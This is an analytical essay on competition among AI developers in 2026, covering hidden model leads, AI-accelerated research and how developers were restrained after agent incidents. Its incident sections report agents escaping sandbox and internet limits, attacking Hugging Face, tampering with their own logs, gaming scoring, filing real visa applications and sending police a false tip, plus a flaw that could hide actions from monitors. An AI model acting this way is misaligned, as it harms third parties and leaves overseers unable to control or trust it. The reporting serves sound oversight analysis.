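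Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The newsletter also describes research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

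Chinese developers trail by only seven months despite their small share of chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply, for example, that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a seventh of the computing power used to train GPT-5. V4-Pro reached almost the same score eight months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the pattern fits Davidson's argument that followers can copy what leaders have to discover. So far, the leaders' advantage in ability is smaller than their advantage in chips. Chips may matter more once the models exist, because a developer with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies.

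### Models that the public can't use

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. It later scored 165 on the cybersecurity index, ahead of GPT-5.5, which also came out in April and scored 162. The June general index listed an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so it could not appear in the ranking. Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician had no score either.

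A ranking of released models understates the leader's advantage if the leader waits longer than its rivals before releasing a model. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a second finishes an equally good model in July and releases it at once. The ranking shows a tie, but the first developer is six months ahead and has used its model for research during those months. If both had waited six months, the ranking would have shown the gap. Leaders have reasons to wait, including safety and keeping their methods from rivals, whereas a developer that is behind needs to release sooner to attract customers.

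The clearest sign of such a gap came in October 2026, when OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced with a model it had not released. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its products would have underestimated it. But its advantage may not have lasted long. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*, by late November Anthropic had used Claude in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Google was also reporting proofs. Either Anthropic and Google caught up within weeks or they had been holding back strong models.

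Some developers disclose how capable a model is but restrict who can use it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use it. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. During testing, that model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners thirteen days before everyone else.

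These restrictions keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but they also limit who can defend themselves. The families with the riverside farmland can use only the AI that companies will sell them. If a company used a private model to forge their title deeds, nine rival products might be too weak to detect the forgery, and a tenth that could detect it might be available only to approved customers. The families' protection would then depend more on whether a land court was an approved customer than on the number of developers.

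### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A hidden lead of a few months would be much more dangerous if the leader's AI were already accelerating its research. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that skills useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But METR tested public models, so the results can't show what developers do with private ones.

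AI models can do some research tasks well, but they can't yet do a researcher's whole job. Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading closed models were good at coding and data analysis but poor at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks. The test was small, and Epoch AI wrote the tasks and set the standards itself.

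The strongest sceptical case uses the developers' own records. METR and *AI 2027* measure progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on this measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in their everyday work than the forecasts predict. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His comparison mostly leaves out Anthropic, another leading developer, because it hasn't published equally detailed data.

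Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. This is less surprising given that AI would have to eliminate half of the total research time to double the pace, and that total includes time spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI could do a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly while the rest took as long as before, a twelve-month project would take nine months, making research only a third faster.

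Cunningham and co-authors judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. If a 10% improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce a further 6%, which in turn produced another 3.6%, and so on, the improvements would add up to about 25%. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would instead produce one slightly larger than itself, and the total would keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it.

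The record so far shows little sign of one developer pulling away. Google closed most of its gap within weeks, going from a model that scored 157 in early September to one that scored 166 in October. The leading group may be moving slightly further ahead of the open-weight models, whose average lag has grown from three months to four.

Even if research became much less than twice as fast, a developer's lead could still grow, as in Sytsma's model, if rivals couldn't copy its work fast enough. If every leading developer's research became 30% faster, their order might not change, but if only one developer's did, rivals that could barely keep up before would start to fall behind. No public measurement shows which of these is happening, partly because the best AI model each developer uses for research may be one that nobody else has tested.

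### What a lead of months would mean

The present gaps between developers look small because AI takes months to improve much. Suppose the first developer to build a certain kind of AI could suddenly do research ten times as fast, and each follower built the same kind of AI only after its present lag. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be when each follower did so, in months of progress at today's pace. It assumes that followers learn nothing extra from the leader in the meantime.

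| Follower | Present lag | If research is twice as fast | If it is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close American rival | 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| Best open-weight model | 4–6 months | 8–12 months | 40–60 months |
| Average Chinese developer | 7 months | 14 months | 70 months |

Only 44 months separate GPT-4 from the models of November 2026. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, people using the best open-weight model could therefore be about as far behind the leader as GPT-4 is behind today's systems. A close rival would be in a much better position. At twice today's pace, all three followers could probably still check the leader's work on many tasks.

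The outcome would also depend on chips, because a follower that caught up would need enough of them to use its new AI. Google could run it on its own chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on suppliers that might prefer to keep the capacity for themselves. Developers compete strongly on models today, but a few companies own most of the chips and their share is growing. The chips are also made by a few companies that nobody could replace within months. If AI progress accelerated, close competition between developers could therefore become competition for control of the chips.

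## How developers were restrained after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several leading developers broke into computer systems or contacted public authorities without anyone telling them to. No developer was far ahead of its rivals, so the incidents show how victims, rivals, staff and governments respond to misconduct when no single developer dominates. They are mainly evidence of how well these groups restrain developers. The agents themselves were easier to restrain than a dominant AI would be, because their developers could still switch them off.

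### What the agents did

The most serious case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards left off. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. The researchers identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

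Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and also tampered with the logs of their own actions. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scoring system never checked how an agent had found its answer. Unlike Thompson's AI, which obeys when it expects a penalty, these agents tried to hide their cheating.

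Some agents refused to take part. A few called the attack unethical and left the message board, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. The objections didn't stop the attack, which is some evidence against plans for AIs to police one another. But all these agents ran on models from one developer, so the case can't show what a rival developer's AI would have done.

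Other developers were careless too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, in tests going back to April. In October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. A model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. In another test, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents acted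 against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results.

### Who noticed, and how fast

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May–August | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
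| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |

No government was the first to notice any of these cases. The State Department received 20 strange applications over several months, but Anthropic reported them.

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, although OpenAI had far better information. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. By then, OpenAI had missed several chances to stop its agents. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, about eight weeks earlier. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's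 security team repaired the damage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI already had tools that would probably have prevented the attack. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later trials, ChatGPT's instructions and controls made a model over 100 times less likely to attack other systems. OpenAI used these protections in its commercial products but not in this test. Market pressure may help explain the difference, because customers can see how a product behaves, but almost nobody outside the company sees an internal test.

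Hugging Face was in a similar position to the families with the riverside farmland, except that it had security engineers and its own AI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun investigating it with open-source models before OpenAI got in touch. This is evidence that victims benefit from having AI that the offending developer doesn't control. The police in Philadelphia had no comparable way to find out where their tip came from, and nobody told them for two months.

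Outside evaluators mattered more after the incidents. The METR and Redwood researchers helped correct OpenAI's July claim that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but they could investigate only because OpenAI invited them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and covered events from June 26 to July 13. That period leaves out most of the weeks in which OpenAI's staff missed the warning signs.

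Somebody eventually noticed all of these incidents. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, which suggests that most victims had not identified the source themselves.

### What the developers gave up

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20, a research model gained internet access without permission, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public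 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

To take these steps, OpenAI redirected staff to security, delayed its research and gave up sales of a finished model. But it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, between the two pauses, and it alone decided when each pause would end. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when training resumed.

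Anthropic slowed down later and did not cite an incident as the reason. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more employees. Smaller research projects continued.

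Anthropic's lead over its closest rival may be only a few months. If it were three months, the six-week delay could use up nearly half of it. The delay would do much less to slow AI progress as a whole. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

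Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Its sceptical author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed safety measures as a possible competitive disadvantage. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though some funds had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding them to its lists.

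### Pressure from rivals and staff

Rivals pushed developers both toward restraint and away from it. In February, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic dropped its most explicit promise of restraint, which was to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised safety policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company without rivals would not have had this reason to weaken its promise.

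In September, competition instead pushed developers toward restraint. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised to do the same. The speed of his reply suggests that neither company wanted to look less responsible than the other. Anthropic's promise let outsiders learn somewhat more. METR based its November estimate on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff, and the finding that progress had doubled was not obviously welcome.

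Other rivals were harder to persuade. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei thinks that competition for staff can spread good practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him on asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Turning down a company for this reason is a form of exit. thezvi cautions that candidates who want to look like a good fit may exaggerate how much they care about safety, and that a practice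 spread in this way may still be far from sufficient.

Staff can also put pressure on their own employers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting. Employees also argued for a slower pace in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. We can't tell how much staff influenced this decision, since their employers were under pressure from several sides. Staff will have less leverage if, as both companies expect, AI comes to do most AI research.

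### What governments could compel

The US government mostly asked for promises. On September 29, leading developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later, Trump created a task force and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the task force declared that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force's statement specified no penalties.

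Jay Clayton, the task force's head, said that if a company's product hacks a website, the company is responsible, even if the AI acted on its own. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he was considering mandatory reporting. In the meantime, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in which they asked developers to preserve evidence, find the cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance covers near-misses as well as incidents, so OpenAI's observations in May and June might have counted. Hoefer identifies a difficulty with any reporting system, which is that a candid report helps prevent the next incident but is just as useful to someone who wants to sue the company.

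Investigators had stronger powers, at least to obtain information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It asked for documents on their incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and eight state attorneys general sued the company in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws. The FTC can conduct its inquiry under existing law. According to The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, it can investigate whether a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceived people about how well its safeguards worked.

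European Union regulators had more direct power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rules also require makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But they apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

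The following table separates the measures that someone other than the developer could enforce from those that depended on its own decision:

| Measure | Who could enforce it | What it cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Only OpenAI | Weeks of delayed research |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Only OpenAI | Delayed or lost sales |
| Anthropic's training delay | Only Anthropic | At least six weeks on its next model |
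| Evaluators inside the companies | Only the companies | Loss of some secrecy |
| White House accord | Nobody | Little that outsiders can see |
| FTC and state subpoenas | The courts | Legal work and disclosure of documents |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Compliance work, with the risk of fines |

The measures that slowed development were all voluntary, and the binding ones had not directly slowed it by early December. VandeHei and Allen observe that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Governments may still have had some influence, because a company that expects a lawsuit or a strict new law has a reason to pause first, and it will usually describe the pause as its own decision.

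### Did competition weaken restraint or produce it?

Competition probably kept the restraint short and conditional. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. This suggests that it accepts alone roughly a fifth of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment.

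Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even the longer delay would be far too short. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. On this view, a race between countries would keep American developers from slowing down enough even if they all merged.

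A common rule could also reduce the number of competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford audits and evaluators more easily than start-ups. If he is right, a law that kept cautious companies from losing ground to competitors might leave fewer companies to check one another. Congress could exempt small developers, but their models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

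The opposing argument is that a lone developer would have faced much less pressure. Competition led OpenAI to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators, let recruits reward the more careful company, and let regulators compare how companies handled similar incidents. It may also have made February's change to Anthropic's policy less important than it looked. By November, Anthropic had no large lead, yet it postponed its training.

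But some of the most useful pressure in 2026 came from organizations other than rival developers. Hugging Face would have had the same reason to expose an attack by a monopolist, and the FTC could have sent the same subpoenas. A monopolist that the government relied on could more easily have ignored them, and it might have refused to give METR access. It could also have paused for much longer without losing ground to a rival. Nobody can observe what a monopolist would have done.

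A single year without a comparison case can't settle the question. The incidents, the staff's complaints, the investigations and the companies' promises all came within about four months, so each pause has several possible causes. Comparing companies within the year doesn't solve this, because Google and OpenAI had different incidents as well as different responses. Counting pauses is also a misleading way to measure restraint. Suppose competition made developers test their agents in a hurry, which caused more incidents and therefore more pauses. A lone developer that took its time might have no incidents and no pauses, and would look less restrained.

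We would learn more about how rivals affect a developer's caution if one developer gained a clear lead while the laws, evaluators and staff stayed the same. It would suggest that rivals had been rushing the developer if it then spent more time on safety, and that rivals had been keeping it careful if it ended the evaluators' access and kept training.
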